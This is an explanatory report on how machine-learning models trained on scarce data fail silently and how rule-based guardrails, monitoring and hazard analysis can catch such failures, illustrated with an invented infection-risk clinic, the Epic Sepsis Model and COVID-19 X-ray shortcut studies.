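# Guardrails and monitoring for AI models trained on scarce data that can fail silently

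## Scarce data, silent failure and guardrails: the basic terms

Developers train a machine-learning model on past cases whose outcomes they know, adjusting it until its answers on those cases come close to the outcomes. Organisations now also want such models where past cases are few, such as for a rare disease, a newly released product, a plant in its first months of operation, or a form of misuse discovered last week. A model trained on so few cases can return well-formed, confident answers that are wrong, and the people who rely on it may take weeks to notice.

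Guardrails and monitoring are the usual protections. A guardrail acts on a single case, for instance by holding back an answer that breaks a rule. Monitoring follows the model over many cases, so that somebody finds out if its performance falls. But many guardrails and most monitors also need data, so the shortage that weakened the model affects them too.

### A constructed example

In this invented example, a clinic uses a model to flag patients who have a serious infection. The model's developers had the records of 600 past patients, 60 of them infected, and split the records into three sets, each with 10% infected.

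| Set | Patients | Infected | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 400 | 40 | Fitting the model |
| Calibration set | 100 | 10 | Setting thresholds, such as the risk above which the clinic flags a patient |
| Test set | 100 | 10 | Estimating performance once the model and thresholds are final |

The developers keep the sets apart because a model nearly always does better on the cases it was fitted to than on new ones. A threshold chosen on the training set would be based on scores that are too good. Performance measured on the calibration set would also look somewhat too good, because the developers picked the threshold that suited those hundred patients. But keeping the sets apart means each patient can be in only one of the three, so each set is smaller. With ten infected patients in the test set, each infection the model misses lowers the measured share of infections caught by ten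 percentage points.

Once the model is in use, the clinic sees 50 patients a week, 5 of them infected, and gets a confirmed outcome for each patient after 30 days. A confirmed outcome that can be used to check a prediction is called a label.

Datasets this small are common in medicine. *Clinical Prediction Models for Contact X‐Ray Brachytherapy in Managing Rectal Cancers*, a scoping review, found medians of 229 patients and 57.5 events (patients with the outcome of interest) per study. The hypothetical clinic has more patients than that but about as many events.

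### Four kinds of scarcity

Data scarcity means having too few examples of the cases that matter, whether for training a model, testing it or checking it in use. A small dataset is the most obvious form, but a large dataset can also contain too few of these cases.

*A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (2025) uses **small sample** to mean a set of cases that is small relative to the population it comes from. The survey distinguishes this from few-shot learning, which refers to methods for learning from very few examples. The usual harm of a small sample is overfitting, in which the model fits accidents of its training cases and then does worse on new ones. It is hard to say how many cases are enough, because machine-learning models lack the well-established methods for choosing a sample size that traditional statistical models have (*Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine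 learning models on health data*). The clinic therefore has no established way to check whether its 400 training patients are enough.

A large dataset can still contain **few examples of the rare event**. A hospital may hold 100,000 records but only 60 cases of the disease it wants to find. Statisticians often count events per variable, the number of cases with the outcome divided by the number of inputs in the model. Half the studies in the brachytherapy review had fewer than ten. With a minimum of ten, the clinic's 40 infected training patients would support a model with four inputs. Having few cases also makes test results less precise. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, a study of X-ray reports, excluded every finding with fewer than ten cases in the test sets and still got wide confidence intervals for some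 of the rest. The clinic's test set, with ten infected patients, would just have met that cutoff. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) describes the standard techniques for re-balancing training data, which are over-sampling the rare class and under-sampling the common one. These change the proportions in the training data, but repeating the clinic's 40 infected records would add no new patients.

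Sometimes there are plenty of records, but none from the setting where the model will be used. A test set from the same source as the training data cannot reveal this problem, because it shares that source's peculiarities. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes a study by Zech and colleagues, which showed that a pneumonia model had learned features of particular hospitals and performed very differently from one hospital to the next, despite strong results in internal tests. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product used in numerous hospitals, which missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of admissions. If the clinic opened a branch in another city, its 600 patients might be a poor guide to the patients there.

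**Few labels after deployment.** Even a model trained on plentiful data can run almost unchecked if its labels arrive late. Kopanitsa followed four clinical models in a large healthcare organisation and recorded how long outcomes took to arrive: 24 to 72 hours for transfers to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for adverse outcomes within a month, and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. For uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, the most important outcomes may come months to years after diagnosis, according to *Uveal Melanoma Ground Truth Labeling in Machine Learning*. The clinic's 30-day delay is well within this range, but it is already long enough that, at any moment, about 214 patients assessed by the model have no confirmed outcome, and about 21 of them are infected. The clinic needs twelve weeks of new patients to match the 60 infections in its historical records,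 then another 30 days for the last labels to arrive.

The remedy depends on the type of shortage. Records from other hospitals would give the clinic more infected patients to train on, though those patients might differ from its own. The extra records would not make the clinic's own outcomes available any sooner.

### Distribution shift

A missing history matters because the new setting may differ from the old one. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Here $x$ stands for the inputs (in the clinic, say, age, temperature and blood values) and $y$ for the outcome. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) sets out a popular classification of shifts, based on which probabilities change and which stay the same.

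In covariate shift, the mix of inputs $P(x)$ changes, while the chance of each outcome for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. The clinic would face covariate shift if it began to take patients from a care home. The new patients would be older, but an 80-year-old with given blood values would be as likely to be infected as before.

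In label shift, also known as prior probability shift, the share of each outcome, $P(y)$, changes, but the characteristics of patients with each outcome stay the same. For example, an outbreak might double the share of infected patients from 10% to 20%, while infected patients look the same as before and so do uninfected ones. If a blood value is nine times as common among infected patients as among uninfected ones, the odds of infection for a patient with this value are $\frac{1}{9} \times 9 = 1$ when 10% are infected, a risk of 50%. When 20% are infected, the odds are $\frac{1}{4} \times 9 = 2.25$, a risk of 69%. A model that still outputs 50% then understates the risk. Anyone who knows the new share of infected patients can correct the figure with the same arithmetic.

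No such correction exists for concept shift, which is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, if a new strain causes little fever, a normal temperature becomes much weaker evidence against infection. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift for any model that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. Concept shift can also leave the mix of inputs unchanged. The mix of answers then stays the same too, because the model computes its answers from the inputs alone, so the change can be detected only from the outcomes.

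A shift is not always harmful. The model may handle the care-home patients well. Deterioration means an actual fall in a deployed model's performance, and much of the difficulty of monitoring is in telling deterioration from a harmless change in the inputs.

### The path of a case

When a patient arrives, the clinic's software first runs an input check, which rejects errors such as a temperature of 370 typed without its decimal point. The model then estimates the patient's risk from the accepted record, and an output check compares the estimate with what the clinic knows from other sources. If the model rates a patient with dangerously low blood pressure as low-risk, the check rejects that answer. When either check rejects a case, it goes to the fallback, which is whatever the system does when it does not use the model's answer. In this clinic, a nurse assesses the patient as nurses did before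 the model was introduced. A monitor collects inputs, answers and, a month later, outcomes across many patients and compares them with past data, without affecting the current patient's care.

The input check and the output check are guardrails. A guardrail is a check or limit around a model that blocks, changes or redirects its inputs, outputs or actions. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines the term more narrowly, as a layer after a language model that accepts or suppresses each output, formally a function $\pi$ that gives each output the value 1 or 0. *Safeguarding large language models* places guardrails between the user and the model, so its definition also covers inputs. Kandikatla and Radeljić use the broadest definition of the three, which includes human oversight. Under all three definitions, the guardrail is separate from the model, so its builders can change it without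 retraining the model.

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes an example of this arrangement. A model extracts nine components from a prescription's directions, and a guardrail compares them with the pharmacy's medication catalogue. If the model extracts the verb "apply" for a tablet and the catalogue lists "take", the system stops and makes no suggestion. The guardrail used a catalogue the pharmacy already had and needed no examples of past errors.

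*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of guardrail for AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. A symbolic guardrail is an explicit rule that a program enforces, and engineers can reason about it and guarantee that it rules out certain actions. A learned guardrail, which the paper calls "neural", is itself a model, and it can make bad outcomes rarer but cannot exclude them. The clinic's temperature limit is a symbolic guardrail. A second model trained to recognise faulty records would be a learned guardrail, and it would need faulty records to learn from. But a rule guarantees only what it specifies. If a nurse types 37.0 for a patient whose temperature is 39.0, the record passes the check and the model works from a wrong temperature.

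### Silent failure

A failure is silent if every monitored signal looks the same during the failure as in normal operation. *FailureAtlas* (2026), which classifies faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, makes a similar distinction for software. Loud failures produce error codes, crashes or timeouts. In a silent failure, the server reports success and passes every standard health check, but the content it returns is wrong.

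Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gives the idea a formal statement. Let $s$ be the state of the system and $\mathcal{M} = \{M_1, \dots, M_n\}$ the measurements that its operators have installed. Each measurement has a distribution of values $\mathcal{D}_{ok}^{M_i}$ that is normal while the system works. Detectability is then

$$\delta(s, \mathcal{M}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } M_i(s) \text{ falls outside } \mathcal{D}_{ok}^{M_i} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

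A system that is failing while $\delta = 0$ is "evaluation-blind", which means the same as failing silently. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on what the operators measure. In its first six months, one of Kopanitsa's four models, which predicted the deterioration of hospital patients, ranked patients by risk almost as well as it had before deployment (0.81 against 0.82, where 1 is perfect). Over the same months, the slope that relates its predicted risks to the observed ones fell from 1.01 to 0.88, where 1 is right, so a hospital that tracked only the ranking would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

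Bajaj calls such blindness incidental because a measurement that could reveal the failure is available but nobody has installed it. Another example is an unconfigured filter for personal data in a model's outputs. Blindness is structural if no function of the available signals could reveal the failure. Bajaj's example is a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, where one wrong formula corrupted the training while all the usual curves looked healthy. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification.

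The distinction helps operators decide whether to switch on a known monitor or look for a new source of information. However, it doesn't account for time, which matters when labels arrive late. Suppose the new strain reaches the clinic and leaves the mix of inputs unchanged. For the first 30 days the blindness is structural, because no input or answer differs from normal. After that the outcomes are on file, and if nobody compares them with the model's answers, the blindness becomes incidental. Scarcity makes the definition even less clear, because with five infected patients a week, the normal range for missed infections is wide, and a real decline in the model's performance can stay inside it for some time.

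A model's confidence can be useless for monitoring, even though it is an obvious signal to watch. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a widely deployed language model that runs on users' devices and found that its confidence signal was saturated and could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

Bajaj classed 19 of 36 incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and the problem came to light through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The incidents came from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. The figure is weaker than it looks, partly because five of the 19 are failures of the evaluation itself, a class that is silent by definition. Without that class, the count is 14 of 31 (45%). Bajaj also assigned the labels alone. A second annotator agreed on all 20 incidents in a sample but had only the definitions of the failure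 classes to work with, so the agreement is no evidence about which incidents were silent. The 50 "real-world incidents" mentioned in the abstract include 14 synthetic composites, which the 53% rightly leaves out. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software with no AI in it, whose faulty accounts led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters.

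The more serious problem with the count is selection bias. Incidents that reach a court or a regulator are severe, and harm that went unnoticed for a long time may be more likely to end up there. *FailureAtlas* points to a bias in the other direction, because engineers mostly find and report the loud failures that their monitoring catches. The count therefore shows that silent failures do serious damage, but it can't be used to estimate what share of failures are silent.

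*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) covers only one system, but in more detail. Wu runs a personal-assistant program built on language models and documented 22 of its failures from eight weeks of operation. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks kept passing during most of the incidents, and in about 70% of cases a person noticed the failure by reading the output. In one incident, an error page got into the stored data, and the model turned it into a fluent industry analysis of a "platform crisis" that had never happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu included only incidents that had a silent phase and a finished investigation, so the collection cannot show what share of failures are silent, and it leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet.

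## Why models trained on little data fail without warning

A trained model computes an answer for any input in the right format. It follows the same steps and returns the same kind of result whether its training data held hundreds of similar cases or none. The clinic's model returns a number between 0 and 1 for every patient, and a nurse who reads 0.93 can't tell from that number how many similar patients were in the training data.

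Too little data makes confident errors of this kind more common. But several of the causes also affect models trained on very large datasets, where collecting more of the same records would not help.

### Confidence far from the training data

Logistic regression is a standard method for estimating the probability of an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Suppose the clinic's model used a single input $x$, a blood value rescaled so that infection is as likely as not at $x = 0$. Its estimate of the risk would be

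$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}},$$

where the weight $w$ sets how steeply the risk rises. With a weight of 1, the risk is 0.88 at $x = 2$. At $x = 20$ it is 0.999999998, which any display would round to 100%. If all 400 training patients had values between −3 and 3, the clinic has no evidence about a patient at 20. The value might come from a faulty analyser or from a patient with some other disease. But the formula has no term for distance from the training patients, so it extends the trend and the estimate approaches certainty.

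A small sample can also cause overconfidence close to the data. Suppose every infected patient in the training set happens to have a positive $x$ and every uninfected patient a negative one. Raising $w$ then always brings every patient's estimate closer to the true outcome, so no finite weight is best. Software stops at some large value unless the developers penalise large weights. At $x = 1$, a weight of 3 gives a risk of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a weight of 1. Such perfect separation is more likely when there are few patients and many inputs.

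Neural networks can also make confident predictions far from their training data. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such a network's confidence tends to 1 as the input moves away from the data without limit in almost every direction.

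The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and that its scores are linear within each region. Anyone who travels from the origin in a straight line must eventually enter a region and stay in it. From then on the score of each class changes at a constant rate. With two classes and an input $\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ is the distance travelled in multiples of $x$, the difference between the scores is $\alpha d + c$ for some constants $d$ and $c$, and the confidence in the first class is

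$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha d + c)}}.$$

The logistic formula applies again, so confidence in the first class goes to 1 if $d$ is positive, and confidence in the other class goes to 1 if $d$ is negative. Neither happens only if the two scores change at exactly the same rate, which hardly ever happens in a trained network.

Corrections applied to the output do not solve this. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the scores by a constant to make the model less confident. In the one-input example, dividing by 2 lowers the estimate at $x = 20$ only to 0.99995. Rejecting low-confidence answers does not help either, because these answers have high confidence. Hein and colleagues also showed that a radial basis function network behaves differently. Each training case contributes to the network's scores by an amount that fades with distance. Far from all the training cases, the scores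 approach zero and each of $K$ classes receives a confidence of about $1/K$. The overconfidence therefore comes from the form of the model. The clinic would still have to know how to interpret this network's estimates, because a nurse might read 50% as a high risk when it means that the model has no similar training cases.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values and body temperature cannot, so the clinic's input check also limits how far a patient can lie from the training data. But a patient can still have a combination of values that no training patient had, even if each value is plausible separately. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training of image networks and penalised any confident predictions on them. The networks then became less confident on noise and on unrelated kinds of image, while their accuracy on the original task stayed about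 the same. This method needs no more labelled cases, but realistic, unfamiliar patients are much harder to invent than noise.

With more training data, fewer patients at the clinic would be far from every example the model was fitted to, but the theorem would still hold.

### Many models fit the same data

Even among familiar patients, the data may not determine which model is right. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Incidental choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, then determine which model it returns. These models may behave very differently on other data.

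Their simplest example is a forecast made early in an epidemic. In the standard model, each infectious person infects $\beta$ others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the case counts reveal nothing else about the two parameters. For instance, $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ gives a rate of 0.1 a day, and so does $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$. Both fit the early counts perfectly. Their forecasts depend on $R = \beta D$, the number of people whom one case infects in total, because the share of the population infected at the peak is

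$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R}.$$

The peak is 15% of the population for $R = 2$ and 1.5% for $R = 1.2$. A forecaster who looked only at the fit would have no reason to doubt either figure.

Scarcity is the only cause of the problem here, because counts from later in the epidemic would resolve it. Epidemiologists who can't wait for those counts use other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus (which narrow down $D$) and surveys of how many people each person meets a day (which narrow down $\beta$).

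D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in models trained on data from the UK Biobank, a large collection of health and genetic records. They built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a model needs only one from each cluster, and each model used a different selection. All performed about equally well on British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British", and a model's result on the British test set poorly predicted its result on this second group (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order). The selection made by a standard tool did slightly better than the others on British participants but no better on the second group.

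The same study included 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting numbers. Their accuracy on the ordinary test was 75.9%, plus or minus about 0.1 percentage points. D'Amour and colleagues then applied stress tests, which probe behaviour that an ordinary test set does not cover, to image classifiers and to medical imaging, language and health-record models. In every area, models with matching ordinary scores performed differently on the stress tests. These were production-grade systems, some of them trained on huge datasets, so having plenty of data does not prevent the problem if the data lacks the cases on which the models differ.

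Scarcity makes matters worse because a small test set cannot separate even models that differ on ordinary cases. A model that really catches 60% of infections has about a one in six chance of catching eight or more of the ten in the clinic's test set, and so can look like a model that catches 80%. Suppose the developers had trained two versions, one relying mostly on fever and one on blood values, and both caught eight. If the strain that causes little fever then reached the clinic, only the version that relied on fever would start to miss patients. The clinic installed just one version, so it has nothing to compare it with. Retraining the model several times and comparing the answers would at least reveal that the choice was arbitrary, and would take some computing time but no new patients.

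### Shortcuts

Training a model several times does not reveal a flaw that all the versions share. One such flaw is reliance on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, surgeons sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before it is photographed, and D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink. Using the ink would improve any model's predictions on those photographs, whatever its random starting numbers. It would also raise the model's score on a test set with the same ink.

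During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers built many models to detect the disease in chest X-rays. Images of infected patients were scarce, so developers often took them from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore coincided perfectly with the diagnosis.

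The models did well on held-out images from the same dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues found that simpler models lost as much, so the network's complexity was not the cause. The gap also persisted when the researchers counted as positive only the images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. They checked this because laboratory tests had identified the Spanish patients, who might often have had no visible signs.

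Maps of the image regions that most affected the answer often highlighted the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the sources. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds much less. The test used only one pair of images, so it shows that the letters could dominate an answer but not how often they did.

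Testing a model at another hospital is the usual safeguard, but it can miss shortcuts that also exist there. DeGrave and colleagues found that models' ability to recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which an X-ray was taken carried over to new hospitals. If men are more often infected in both places, a model that has learned to recognise men will look somewhat competent in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance reflected the disease itself. That is plausible, since half of the performance disappeared and shared shortcuts probably account for some of the rest, but the researchers did not measure how much.

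Better-matched sources reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used special-purpose models to check COVID-19 datasets for particular shortcuts. Differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. One of the three was the Spanish collection of positive images that DeGrave and colleagues had combined with negative images from the same region. The models they trained on this combined data still did well on their own test set and poorly elsewhere. A dataset can evidently pass a check for two known shortcuts and still contain others.

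A systematic review one year into the COVID-19 pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason, and notes that shortcuts also occur outside COVID-19 and that adding data does not necessarily help. A thousand more positive images from the same websites would only have strengthened the link between source and diagnosis.

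Scarcity matters here mainly because it leads developers to add data from other sources. Suppose the clinic added 300 infected patients from a regional hospital to its own 60. The hospital's records always include a lactate test, and the clinic's never do. A model that flagged every record with a lactate value would catch 300 of the 360 infections in the combined data (83%) with no false alarms. It would do about as well on a test set drawn from the same pool, but it would miss every infection at the clinic.

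### The Epic Sepsis Model

Models can also use clinicians' decisions as a shortcut. The Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by the health-record software company Epic Systems, included among its inputs whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics usually suspect an infection already. A model can therefore score well by relying on doctors' suspicions, but its alerts then come too late to be of much use.

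Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model after hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well it ranked patients. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, *External Validation* found an AUC of 0.63, substantially below what the developer had reported. As cited earlier from this study, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of stays. Only about one in eight of those alerts concerned a patient with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

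The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who criticized Epic for defining sepsis by billing codes. The researcher considered the codes imprecise and of little clinical meaning, but did not think Epic had miscalculated. This explanation does not involve a shortage of training records. The model produced scores and alerts as designed, and a patient it missed looked on the screen like any patient without sepsis.

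Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed both versions through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new one. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The developers seem to have fixed much of what was wrong with the original, so the 2021 figures no longer describe the current product. But according to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model as of August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

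The new version can also fail without warning. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that used a threshold of 37 when it needed 14 would catch far fewer than 60%, and no error message would appear. Epic also recommends ignoring the scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in that first hour without a blood count, and the study excluded them because the model had no reliable score for them.

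The new version's measured performance also depends on how it is evaluated. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran it without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, with its scores hidden from staff. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies use only one per patient. The researchers first did the same, using the highest score of the whole stay for patients without sepsis and the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with it, and got an AUC of 0.86. They then took the recent scores at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor facing an alert wants to know. The average AUC was 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

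The one-score method overstates the model's performance because it uses the time sepsis began to decide which scores count, and discards false alerts from earlier in the same patient's stay. Wong, Currey and colleagues also evaluated individual scores and found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Their sites had tuned the model, and the researchers did not average hour by hour, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But a hospital that knew only the 0.86 figure would have had little warning of how many alerts its staff would have to dismiss.

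### Subgroups hidden in an average

A model can also do badly for one group of patients while its average looks good. Suppose one in ten of the clinic's infected patients takes a drug that suppresses fever, and the model misses all of them. If it catches 89% of the others, it catches $0.9 \times 89\% + 0.1 \times 0\% = 80\%$ overall, which looks like a decent result. There is also a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that none of the ten infected patients in the test set takes the drug, in which case no analysis of the test set could find the problem.

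Medical machine learning researchers, including Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020), look for such failures by calculating performance separately for each subgroup. Tuttle and colleagues did this for the Epic model. At an alert threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model detected 62% of sepsis cases overall but only 35% of those in patients under 34.

| Age group | Sepsis cases | Cases caught | Patients without sepsis correctly left alone | AUC |
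|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 0.75 |
| All | 1,049 | 62.0% | 87.6% | 0.86 |

The model ranked young patients well, but the alert threshold was too high for them. They seldom score as high as 25, even when they are developing sepsis, so a lower threshold would have caught more cases. Among patients over 69, the model found most cases but also raised an alert for nearly a third of those without sepsis, and its ranking was clearly worse than in the other groups. This isn't visible in the overall AUC of 0.86, because easy comparisons between old patients with sepsis and young patients without it raise the average.

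Large datasets can also contain hidden subgroups, but with almost 32,000 hospital stays, Tuttle and colleagues could at least measure the difference. Only 54 of the young patients had sepsis, so the true share caught is somewhere between about 24% and 49%, still well below the average. The clinic could not measure such a difference with ten infected patients. It would also need to have recorded the relevant characteristic. If nobody noted which patients took the drug, it could not identify them as a group even in a very large dataset.

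### Faults in code and data pipelines

A sound model can also give wrong answers because the software around it prepares the data wrongly. *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (Meijer, Ohl and colleagues, 2026) studies silent semantic faults, which are mistakes in training code that misuse a method and may harm its predictions without causing a crash. It focuses on random forests, a popular method in which many decision trees vote on the answer, and lists 11 types of fault.

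One type of silent failure comes from unequal preprocessing, where the program treats the training data and later data differently. Suppose the clinic records a patient's cough as "dry", "none" or "productive". The model needs numbers, so LabelEncoder, a standard tool from the software library scikit-learn, turns the three words into 0, 1 and 2. The programmer should save this mapping and use it for new patients. If the tool instead builds a new mapping from each day's patients, then on a day when nobody has a dry cough, "none" becomes 0 and "productive" becomes 1. The model now treats patients without a cough as if they had a dry one. All the numbers are in the permitted range, so input checks don't catch the error, and the model returns risk estimates that look normal.

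LabelEncoder sorts words before assigning codes, so the codes for two sets of data differ only when one set contains a word that the other lacks. Meijer and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the order in which words appear in the data, but that order has no effect. Missing words are more likely in small batches, so the fault is a particular danger at a clinic with 50 patients a week. It might also come and go from one day to the next.

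Their tool, dille, looks for the faults without running the code:

- It rewrites the script in a standard form and draws a graph of every step from loading the data to training the model and using it.
- It compares the steps with 46 rules about how programmers should use random forests. To find unequal preprocessing, for example, it checks that every encoding step fitted to the training data appears again on the path to prediction, where the code must apply it without refitting.
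- For faults that depend on the data, such as a rare outcome that the model may neglect, it takes summary figures from the dataset and works out how each step changes them. A script that gives the rare outcome extra weight therefore passes.

Using only the summary figures, the tool found 591 of the 595 faults it found with full access to the data, so a clinic could use it without handing over patient records.

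Meijer and colleagues applied the tool to notebooks (scripts that mix code and results) from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. They found 595 faults in 451 notebooks for which they had the data. Of those faults, 435 were missing random seeds, which make a result hard to reproduce but don't make its predictions wrong. 18% of the notebooks had at least one other fault. In a larger set of 5,563 notebooks, which the tool analysed without any data, the share was 10%.

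Even the 18% figure has to be interpreted with care. Nearly half of the remaining 160 faults were of one type, trees trained on samples that overlap too much, and the independent expert who reviewed the results was not familiar with it. Unequal preprocessing, which is more clearly harmful, accounted for 22. The reviewers checked 37 faults by hand and agreed on 31, of which 29 (94%) were real, although Meijer and colleagues report 91%. Only 60% of the tool's reports of unequal preprocessing were correct. Nobody counted the faults that the tool missed, and the study examined competition notebooks rather than hospital software. It therefore shows that such mistakes are common in ordinary practice but does not give a rate for deployed systems.

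Most of these faults have nothing to do with the amount of data, but scarcity makes them harder to notice, because poor performance is often the only symptom and developers expect it from a model trained on few cases. A sound model that catches 80% of infections overall has about a one in eight chance of catching six or fewer of the ten in the clinic's test set. If the developers saw six, they could easily blame bad luck or too few patients and never look for the fault in the code.

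## Guardrails built from rules and expert knowledge

The clinic's test set is too small to measure the model's error rate precisely. But the clinic could set up its checks on temperature and blood pressure without any test patients, because doctors, nurses and engineers already know a lot about the setting where a model will work. Developers can write this knowledge down as rules and enforce them from the first day of use.

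### From an intended use to a limit

Developers can derive a rule from the model's intended use. They name a harm that could result from that use and trace a path by which the model could contribute to it. They then look for a signal on that path that software can observe before the harm happens, set a limit for it, and decide what the system does when a case crosses that limit.

The clinic wants its model to help nurses decide which adults need urgent tests for infection. The worst harm is that an infected patient goes home untreated, which can happen in several ways. The limits in this table are invented for the example.

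| Harm | Path to the harm | Observable signal | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected patient goes home | Model gives a low estimate to a patient in shock | Systolic blood pressure | No low-risk estimate below 90 mmHg | Nurse assesses the patient |
| Infected patient goes home | Someone mistypes the temperature | Temperature | 30 to 43 °C | Software asks for the value again |
| Infected patient goes home | Software fills in a missing blood result with an average | Empty field | No estimate without a blood count | Nurse decides whether to wait |
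| Infected patient goes home | Model scores a child, though it learned only from adults | Age | 18 to 90 | Nurse assesses the patient |
| Treatment starts too late | Estimate arrives after the nurse has moved on | Minutes since arrival | 30 minutes | Nurse assesses the patient without the model |

None of these rows required a record of a past failure. But the table has no row for an infected patient whose values all look ordinary and whom the model wrongly rates as low-risk. The clinic has no signal on which to set a limit for such a patient.

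### Hazard analysis

The table is only as good as its list of paths, and safety engineers have methods for making such lists more complete. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which hospitals borrowed from the aerospace and car industries, a team maps a process step by step and asks how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs ($O$), how severe it is ($S$) and how hard it is to detect ($D$). The product is the risk priority number:

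$$RPN = O \times S \times D.$$

The detection score gives silent failures extra weight. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, analysed a simplified example of a clinic where an AI system looks for tumours in scans. A hardware failure scored $1 \times 5 \times 1 = 5$ because it is rare and obvious. A non-robust model scored $3 \times 8 \times 10 = 240$, the highest score in the analysis, because it could miss a tumour without anyone noticing.

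They gave an input outside the model's valid range a score of only $2 \times 5 \times 3 = 30$, since they expected staff to recognise the faulty output. That is reasonable if someone feeds in the wrong kind of scan, but much less so for an unusual patient, because models often return confident, normal-looking answers far from their training data. With a detection score of 10 instead of 3, the same failure would score 100.

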